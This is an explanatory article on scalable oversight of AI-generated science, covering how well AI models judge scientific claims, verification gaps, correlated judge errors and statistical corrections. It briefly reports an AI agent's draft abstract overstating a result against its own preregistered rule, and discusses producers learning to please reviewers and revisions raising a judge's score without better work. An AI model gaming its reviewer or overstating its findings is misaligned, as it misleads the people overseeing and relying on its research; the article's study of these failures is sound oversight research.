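# Scalable oversight of AI-produced science: can models judge whether scientific claims are correct?

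## What it means for a model to judge a scientific claim

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems doing work that people cannot check well unaided. Science has become one of its most pressing applications because AI systems now produce proofs, data analyses and complete papers faster than researchers can read them. The people who run these systems increasingly use AI models to check this work too. How well that works depends at least as much on the kind of claim as on the model.

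A case from October 2026 shows what judging a scientific claim involves. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an AI agent running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol choose its own research questions and write five papers. For one paper, the agent asked whether satellite embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water regimes when data on terrain, surface water and drainage are already available. These embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes to summarise how a patch of land looks from orbit. The abstract of the agent's draft reported an improvement.

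A second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then reviewed the draft with access to the code, data and logs. It reran the analysis, got the same numbers, and regenerated the submitted paper byte for byte. The conclusion was still unsound. The agent's planned null controls, which shuffled the embeddings or changed the random seed, moved the score as much as the real embeddings did. The abstract also ignored a rule the agent had written, before seeing any results, for when an improvement would count. After the review, the agent revised its main result to say that an improvement due to the embeddings was "not established".

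Two more AI reviewers later read the five papers without the code or data and gave the wetland paper average correctness scores of 4.5 and 4.0 out of 5. But they read the corrected version, so we can't tell from their scores whether a reviewer with only the text would have caught the original mistake.

### Scalable oversight, from 2016 to 2026

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described scalable oversight as the problem that arises when a designer knows what a good outcome is, or can find out by asking someone, but it is impractical to ask often. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. The robot could settle each case by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object. It has to extrapolate from a few answers, and may do so badly.

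*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from cost to ability. It describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where supervision means supplying labels, reward signals or critiques. Such systems did not yet exist, so the researchers used a design that Cotra had proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching. The model knows more than its supervisors but less than a group of experts, who take no part until the end, when they assess how well the supervisors did.

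In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The trial was small, with four participants per task in the final analysis. Bowman and colleagues also listed more elaborate schemes. In debate, a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train a critic model and use its critiques to supervise the main one. Four years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identified no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

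Meanwhile, the volume of work that needed oversight grew. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), lists one system, The AI Scientist, that wrote papers for roughly $15 each and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of The AI Scientist's manuscripts had passed the first round of peer review for a workshop.

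By September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, had run groups of AI agents for a few weeks on subscriptions costing $800 a month (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). The agents produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 programmes of experiments. Reviewing it all would take one person more than seven months at three working days per paper or programme, which the researchers consider short for a careful check. They add that they may lack the ability as well as the time to check some results, so they may face both forms of the oversight problem.

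Science is also a hard case because a paper is worth writing only if nobody already knows the answer, whereas the questions in the 2022 trial had an answer key. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks for tests that cover tasks without a uniquely verifiable solution, such as giving research advice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the same institute call such tasks "fuzzy" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, meaning that the tasks lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

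Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training a model on human approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are weakest, because the model learns to make fewer of the mistakes they notice. They don't measure this effect, but it would explain why fluent writing is a poor guide to whether a claim is correct. A language model can write as smoothly about a wrong result as about a correct one. Having another model check the work helps if models are better at checking work than at producing it. This advantage, called the verification gap, can be zero or negative.

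### What would settle a claim

Different scientific claims need different checks to settle them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the available checks in eight tiers, based on whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Five kinds of claim are enough to sort the evidence on AI judges, and the Purdue agents produced examples of several.

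Some claims need a formal proof. One of the Purdue drafts disproves a published conjecture in optimisation theory, and its main result passed Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Readers therefore don't have to trust the agents' logic, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the draft claims in English, which Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet done.

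Other claims can be judged by rerunning a calculation, provided the program that reruns it is sound. The same agents reported lower bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, each with a certificate that a separate program could check. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. Rechecking the old records left 188 bounds, and a new campaign with the repaired program certified 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but dozens had lacked a valid justification.

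Whether a statement about the literature is correct depends on whether the cited source supports it. Invented references, the crudest failure, have become rarer. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that found none among 1,814 references in 49 papers by one AI system. Checking whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it still requires reading the source.

Some claims can be decided only by a physical experiment. The Purdue agents proposed laboratory programmes in catalysis and ranked four of them, but no one has run any. A judge can assess whether such a proposal is sensible, but not whether the catalyst works.

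The last kind of judgement is about soundness or novelty, meaning whether the evidence supports the conclusion or whether the result is new and worth having. The wetland abstract failed on soundness. Reviewers can disagree on these judgements, and a rerun cannot settle which of them is right. One AI reviewer gave another of Fujimura's papers, on temperature forecasts, 6 out of 10 in both of its reviews and asked for minor revisions. The other gave it 4 both times and once recommended rejection.

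One paper usually contains several of these kinds. In an example from Ding and colleagues, follow-up observations test an astronomy agent's choice of where to point the telescope, but nothing tests its reading of the spectrum that comes back. They warn that the well-checked part of such work makes the rest seem more credible.

The accuracy of an AI system's claims can vary a lot with the kind of claim. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyses datasets and searches the literature. Scientists tested 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the system's own evidence. They confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis, 82.1% of those based on literature, and 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last percentage is rough, since it fits 11 correct statements out of 19, but the drop is large.

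### Measuring a judge

The *producer* is the model or system that makes a claim, and the *judge* is the model that decides whether the claim is correct or sound, or scores it. When one model does both, this is *self-judgement*, which is common and sometimes easy to overlook. Lu and colleagues describe a system that performs its own peer review. In the Purdue runs, a fresh agent with no memory of the work reviewed every result, but this was still self-judgement because the agent was a new session of the same model. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that such a reviewer can share the blind spots of the agent it reviews, so they had models from two companies check some of each other's work.

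Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with *reference labels*, which are verdicts they treat as correct. A label may come from an error they planted in a paper, an expert's grade or a machine-checked proof. If the label is wrong, the test can count a correct verdict as a mistake. *Recall* is the share of labelled errors that the judge reports, and *precision* is the share of its error reports that match labelled errors. The *false-positive rate* is the share of items labelled correct that the judge reports as errors. The *base rate* is the share of claims that are wrong, which does not depend on the judge.

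How far a judge's approval can be trusted depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that are wrong. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong claims (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones (its false-positive rate). If 20 of 100 claims are wrong, the judge misses 4 of them and passes 72 of the 80 correct claims, so 4 of the 76 claims that pass, about 5%, are wrong. If 60 of the 100 are wrong, it misses 12 and passes 36 of the 40 correct claims, so 12 of the 48 that pass, or 25%, are wrong. A laboratory that could tolerate about one bad result in twenty could rely on this judge in the first case but not in the second.

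If a share b of claims are wrong, and a model flags wrong claims with recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of wrong claims among those that pass is b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Real base rates vary widely. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that about 6% of 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026 had a major error, meaning a central claim that needed reworking. Among 137 preprints from August and September, the share was about 1.5%. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports such problems in 114 of 135 papers, all AI-generated. The table applies the same hypothetical judge to each setting.

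| Base rate | Where the rate comes from | Precision of error reports | Wrong among passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Proofs and Prompts, recent mathematics preprints | 11% | 0.3% |
| 6% | Proofs and Prompts, earlier mathematics preprints | 34% | 1.4% |
| 20% | Worked example; close to the overall rate in Mitchener and colleagues | 67% | 5% |
| 42% | Mitchener and colleagues, interpretive statements | 85% | 14% |
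| 60% | Worked example | 92% | 25% |
| 84% | EconoTimes, AI-generated papers | 98% | 55% |

The last two columns rise together as errors become more common. When errors are rare, most of the judge's alarms are false and checking them wastes a good deal of time, but nearly everything it passes is correct. When errors are common, almost every alarm is justified, but more than half of what it passes can still be wrong. Precision alone is therefore misleading, because it is highest on the papers where the judge's approval is least reliable.

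The settings are not strictly comparable, since integrity defects are a broader category than false theorems. The table also holds recall fixed at 80%, which is optimistic. Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. The errors that remain will tend to be ones such a model misses, so a similar judge would catch fewer than 80% of them.

### Three uses of a judge

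How much harm an error does depends on how the verdict is used. The harm is smallest when the verdict only advises a person. The AAAI-26 conference, for example, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. King and Worthington (2026) call this the largest such deployment so far in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. In their own experiments, they found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. A mistaken AI review can waste an editor's time or sway a decision, but the editor has other reviews and can overrule it.

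A judge's error does more harm when the judge filters output. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a reviewer agent scores each draft, and a score below a threshold such as 8 triggers new experiments, a rewrite and another review. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that human reviewers read only 33 of the system's 86 papers. When no person reads a paper, any error the judge misses stays in the finished work, and the last column of the table applies in full.

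In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use one AI reviewer both to guide an AI scientist's revisions and to score the result. Because revisions could raise that reviewer's score without improving the paper, the researchers had a second, independent AI reviewer score some of the revisions. It also gave the later drafts higher scores.

A judge's errors do the most harm when its scores are used as a training reward, because they then change the model producing the claims. If the judge favours confident phrasing, the producer learns to use it in everything it writes afterwards. Ding and colleagues describe this as the reviewer's biases becoming the producer's objective. Training also requires far more verdicts than people could supply, which pushes developers towards judges that are cheap to run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends delegating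 oversight to such models, but acknowledges that they will be less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

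## What theory and statistics say about an imperfect judge

Handing oversight to a weaker model makes sense only if checking work takes less ability than producing it. This is clearly true for some problems. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and ends where it began. Finding one in a large network can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Similarly, the factors of a large number are hard to find but can be checked by multiplying them together.

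A language model can learn to check answers to a problem without learning to find them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model to score genuine Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every node in a network exactly once and return to the start) above false ones. On new networks, it ranked the genuine cycle higher 99.3% of the time. When the researchers had the same model generate cycles, it never produced a correct one, even for networks from its training set.

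Applying the argument to science requires assuming that an easy test separates right answers from wrong ones. Such a test exists for formal proofs and numerical certificates, but not for questions of soundness.

One also has to assume that the answer contains everything needed to check it. A proposed route through a network does, but a paper usually leaves out the analyses that its author tried and dropped. A paper's conclusion also often depends on something being absent, such as a confounding factor or an earlier paper with the same result. Absence is hard to check even in mathematics. A single route can prove that a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start, but nobody knows a comparably short kind of proof that works for every network without one.

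The remaining assumption is that the judge can carry out the test. That is a question about particular models, and experiments can answer it.

### The verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the verification gap a formal definition. Take a model f that answers questions and a model g that scores the answers. Let J(f) be the average quality of f's answers, for instance the share that are correct. Then keep only the answers that g scores highly, or give them more weight, and call the result f[g]. The gap is

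gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

In self-judgement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. As a judge, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% among all answers to 73% among the accepted ones, and the gap is 13 points. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, 60% of the accepted answers would still be right and the gap would be zero. A judge that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative gap.

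Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. In the example, that is 13 points out of a possible 40, or about a third. The relative gap takes into account that a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, and that its few remaining errors are probably subtle.

The definition helps explain why a model can't improve itself indefinitely. In one common method of self-improvement, a model answers questions, filters its own answers and then trains on the ones it kept. If training reproduces the quality of the filtered answers to within an error ε, the model's gain in accuracy is within ε of the gap. Once the gap reaches zero, another round of training can change accuracy by at most ε.

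Song and colleagues observed this in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for small and large models, probably because training removes the errors the model can recognise, so the same filter finds fewer each round. The models' answers also became less varied. When the researchers drew many answers per question, the chance that at least one was right fell, perhaps because the models had rejected correct answers that they rarely produced.

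Whether there is a gap depends on the task and the model. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every size of the Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. More surprisingly, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained nothing from checking its own completed four-by-four sudoku grids, a trivial task for a person. The 72-billion-parameter version solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but filtering raised this by 17 points. The researchers suspect that most models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked sudoku.

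They also paired different models as generator and judge. The gap grew as the judge became stronger and shrank as the generator became stronger, since a better generator makes errors that are harder to spot. The least favourable pairing is therefore a weak judge overseeing a strong generator, and Song and colleagues found that the gap for this pairing was not always positive. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but the gap should still depend on both models' abilities in the same way.

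*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the earlier trivia result. It distinguishes three kinds of gap between producing an answer and judging one. The gap is computational for problems like the Hamiltonian cycle, aesthetic when one can recognise quality one can't match, and factual when one can recognise a fact one can't recall. To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could state each fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one.

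The models learned to recognise facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to state the facts much faster than the ability to recognise them. So there is a factual gap, but it covers only facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise and too rarely to recall. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them.

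The two studies may differ because they used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues mainly asked models about false answers that the models had not produced, while Song and colleagues asked models about their own answers. A model's own mistakes are, almost by definition, plausible to it.

After models had learned a fact, Davidson and colleagues trained them on a version with a new answer. The models switched to stating the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and the new. Nothing in the new training text indicated that the old answer was wrong. Scientific results often change in the same way, with a new estimate appearing in one paper while the old one stays in hundreds of others. A model that judges claims from memory could therefore accept either estimate.

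Relative to people, models can also be better at producing answers than at checking them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks. In one version of each task, they had to write an answer, and in the other they had to choose the correct one from a list. On 10 of the 13 tasks, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. This shows that one can't infer a model's skill as a judge from its skill as an author, the way one might with a human expert. Because the comparison is with people, it doesn't show a negative gap in Song and colleagues' sense.

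A judge's measured recall depends heavily on which errors the testers chose. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% when the wrong summaries were on unrelated topics and 19% when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both cases.

Judges newer than GPT-4 still overlook small changes in scientific claims. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges original and edited versions of scientific claims and asked whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the correct verdict, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by turning "may improve" into "improves". Human annotators classified the edits. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when it should have stayed the same, but changed it only 31.9% of the time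 when it should have changed.

All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had been changed to cover more cases than when it had been changed to sound more certain. This weakness is a problem in judging scientific writing, where overstatement often consists of a missing "may". Chen and colleagues point out that stability alone proves little, because a judge that gave everything the same verdict would be perfectly stable.

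### Judges that miss the same errors

An obvious remedy for an imperfect judge is to add a second one. Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But judges often find the same errors hard. If each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m).

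With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the figure for independent judges.

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent votes. This number rises toward 1/ρ as k grows but never exceeds it, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size provides no more information than two independent judges.

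| Correlation between errors | Both of two judges miss | Second judge catches what the first missed | Independent votes in a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 0.39 | 10% | 49% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 4% | 1.0 |

Wrongly assuming that judges err independently does the most harm where wrong claims are common. The judge from the earlier example has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. In a collection where 60% of claims are wrong, 25% of the claims it passes are wrong. If a claim has to pass two such judges that err independently, the share falls to 7%. If the judges' misses have a correlation of 0.5, and so do their false alarms, it falls only to 17%.

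Measured correlations between models' errors are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

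The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, against 71.8% for the best single model. On two further datasets the best model beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli supplied the correct labels.

The models may have been marked wrong together partly because the sentences were ambiguous and people disagreed about them too. Kohli partly controlled for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed before estimating how independent judges would do. On the first dataset, disagreement explained only 7% of the shortfall, or about 14% with finer groups. The test measures agreement with a popular reading of short sentences, so the correlation could be higher or lower for errors in a proof or a dataset.

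Asking the same model several times is worse than asking different ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts from single judges and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. By the formula above, five such votes are worth between 1.0 and 1.4 independent votes. Mixing model families also helped less than it would have if the judges were independent, at least when they all had the same prompt.

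Changing the method of checking may help more. Song and colleagues had one model check its answers in several ways, for example by estimating the probability that an answer was correct and, separately, by reasoning about it before giving a score. The methods' verdicts correlated only weakly, and keeping only answers that passed every check usually gave a larger gap than any single method. Rerunning the code or using a proof assistant provides a more independent check, because its failures have little to do with what leads a language model to accept a claim.

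Better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and found that mistakes overlapped more among more accurate models.

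Shared mistakes also distort scores. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. A judge that shares a producer's misconception will mark it as correct, whether or not the two models come from the same company. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the upward trend may not have continued at the same rate.

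### Correcting an observed pass rate

If a judge's error rates are known, one can estimate the share of claims that are correct from the share it passes. Rogan and Gladen published the usual method in epidemiology in 1978, for imperfect medical tests. It uses *sensitivity*, the share of correct claims the judge passes, and *specificity*, the share of wrong claims it rejects. In the terms used so far, sensitivity is one minus the judge's false-positive rate, and specificity is its recall for errors.

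The claims that pass are the correct ones the judge accepts plus the wrong ones it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a good judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 62% of a batch of papers, the estimated share of correct papers is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 60%. If the observed pass rate is off by 2 points, the estimate is off by about 3.

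Now suppose a judge passes 92% of sound work and 74% of unsound work. Its sensitivity is 0.92, its specificity is 0.26 and the denominator shrinks to 0.18. The pass rate can therefore range only from 74%, when every paper is unsound, to 92%, when every paper is sound. If 60% of the papers are sound, the judge passes 84.8%. If the observed rate is 2 points lower or higher than that, the estimated share of sound papers becomes 49% or 71%, an error of 11 points either way.

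Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected pass rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. By their formula, the two rates are equal at 67% for the good judge and 90% for the lenient judge, so the lenient judge will make nearly any collection of papers look better than it is. It also makes real progress hard to see, because if a laboratory raised its share of sound papers from 60% to 70%, the lenient judge's pass rate would rise by less than 2 points.

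In practice, researchers have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with expert labels, and errors in those estimates grow in the same way. Suppose experts label 100 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, and the judge can rate as many new papers as needed. If the true share of sound papers is 60%, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about ±7 points for the good judge and ±26 points for the lenient one. The lenient judge therefore only narrows the share of sound papers to between roughly 34% and 86%.

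The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly one. Such a judge passes sound and unsound work at the same rate, so its verdicts can't be used to estimate how much of the work is unsound, however much data there is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to exclude this case from its analysis. The formula also applies only to a batch as a whole, so it can estimate that 40% of the papers are unsound but can't identify which ones.

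Even with the good judge, the corrected estimate is only about as precise as averaging 200 expert labels drawn at random from the new batch, which would also give a margin of about ±7 points without a judge. The correction is mainly useful because a laboratory can, in principle, label papers once and reuse the judge's error rates on later batches, including batches with a different share of wrong claims.

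That only works if the error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator in the formula, was 0.38 when the judge Mistral Large marked Qwen 2.5 7B's answers. It was 0.09, barely distinguishable from guessing, when the same judge marked Gemma 3 12B's. On mathematics questions the two figures were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

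Correcting scores with a mismatched calibration can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using one model's calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The same could happen to a laboratory that measures its judge on human-written papers and then uses it on AI-written ones, or that keeps the old calibration after upgrading the producer. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately for each model before deciding whether the results are similar enough to use one calibration for all of them.

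### How many expert labels a judge can save

Measuring the judge separately for each producer requires much of the labelling that the judge was meant to replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much labelling a judge can still save. In their setup, experts label a random sample of a model's outputs, the judge rates those outputs and any number of others, and a statistical method combines the two sets of ratings to estimate the model's true score. A simple version averages the judge's verdicts over the large set and adds the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts on the small set.

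Dorner and colleagues require the method to be unbiased, meaning that it must give the right score on average however the judge errs. They prove that, at best, such a method is as precise as using 1 / (1 − r²) times as many expert labels without the judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They also show that r² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many verdicts it gives.

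If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who approves every answer unread will agree with the experts 90% of the time. A judge with 90% agreement or less is therefore no more accurate than someone who approves everything. Its rejections may still help identify real errors, but it makes at least as many mistakes as there are errors to find. The limit therefore matters more as producers improve. A judge with 90% agreement looks excellent, but the theorem applies to it when the producer is right 95% of the time.

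A judge above the threshold may still save few expert labels. In the earlier example with 60% sound papers, the good judge agrees with experts on 86% of papers and the lenient judge on 66%, while approving every paper would give 60% agreement. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, the good judge makes 200 expert labels worth about 400, and the lenient judge makes them worth about 213.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and on human preferences between chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two, and was often much smaller, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

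The theorem's limit can be avoided in several ways, and the most important is a large verification gap, where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues assume the two are about equally hard. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the producer, their more general bound rises from two to eight. Claims that come with a certificate or a rerunnable calculation can meet this condition, and debate between models is an attempt to create it for other claims. A specialised judge with plenty of training data might also meet it.

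Choosing which outputs the experts label, instead of sampling them evenly, could also beat the limit, although in Dorner and colleagues' experiments this rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two. A laboratory can save far more labels if it gives up the requirement of an unbiased estimate and assumes that the judge's error rates carry over from earlier work, but it then takes the risk Fiedler describes. The theorem is about estimating an average score. It does not limit how useful a judge is for finding particular errors, where a single correct report that an expert can confirm may be very valuable.

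### Agreement, chance and changing rankings

Many developers choose a judge by how often its verdicts match human ones. This number can be impressive for a judge with no skill at all. If 90% of papers are sound and a judge passes 90% of them at random, it agrees with the correct verdict 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that remained possible:

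kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The random judge has a kappa of zero, and a perfect one has a kappa of one.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) covers about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, every judge's raw agreement exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The gap averaged 24 points on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, and 10 points on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers.

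Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. But Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement without the cases that people had called a tie, and they seem to have included those cases for kappa. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the judges' trouble with ties, which is a real weakness that the raw agreement figure hides, but is different from lucky guessing.

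The judges' ranking changed between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Part of this is noise, since all 21 judges were within 14 points of kappa on MT-Bench and tiny differences could reorder them. On JudgeBench, by contrast, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A developer who picked a judge by its record on human preferences could easily end up with one that is poor at recognising correct answers, the skill scientific work needs.

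Consistent verdicts aren't good evidence of a judge's quality either. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as judges, almost always repeated their verdicts but clearly favoured answers in a particular position, regardless of content. Running such a judge again won't reveal the bias, because it will make the same mistake each time.

Other studies also found that judges' performance doesn't transfer well. When Yang and colleagues tested judges on several datasets, a different model performed best on each of the three that compared pairs of answers. Performance can vary just as much within one benchmark. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that passed the paper's overall test on 485 items. On the subset about following precise instructions, with a strict prompt, it picked the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 cases.

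Agreement with the labels can make a judge look better than it is. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers, such as length. Across five public datasets, these predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge could get much of its agreement there by preferring answers that look better.

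## Tests on papers with known errors

To measure a judge's recall on whole papers, researchers need papers with known errors. Some plant errors in sound papers, and others collect papers that the authors later corrected or retracted.

Planting errors gives researchers more control. They know where each error is, they can make it subtle or glaring, and they can use papers too recent to have been in any model's training data. They can also show the judge the unaltered paper and count the errors it reports. But planted errors may not resemble the mistakes scientists make, because researchers can only plant errors that they come up with or generate with a model. The original papers also have flaws, so a reported error that wasn't planted may still be real.

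Corrected and retracted papers contain mistakes that real authors made and failed to notice. They can show whether a judge would have helped in practice, but only with errors that someone eventually found and the authors admitted. The sample leaves out errors that nobody has found yet, which a laboratory most needs a judge to catch. Suitable papers are also scarce, and a newer model may have read the retraction notice during training.

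### Policy papers and clinical trials

The highest scores come from tests on economics and medicine. Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers, each about the effects of a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. Paying experts to review them all would have cost too much, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested whether models could do it. They wrote a codebook of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measured how many errors of those types different judges found. It covers claims that are either true or false, such as which dataset and regression a paper used and what the estimate was.

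The share of errors that models found rose quickly, from around 30% for the first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the study, to five in six for the best models by February 2026. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%. The lowest price at which a judge could find half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall drops when a paper contains more than one, though they haven't yet tested all the newest models on papers with two errors. They also found that the judges' confidence scores are poorly calibrated, meaning that they are a bad guide to how often a judge is right. A laboratory therefore can't use those scores to decide which papers a person should read.

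The 99% recall also has no matching precision figure, because the researchers measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. Precision matters because a judge can raise its recall simply by reporting more problems, and one that objected to every sentence would be useless even though it missed nothing.

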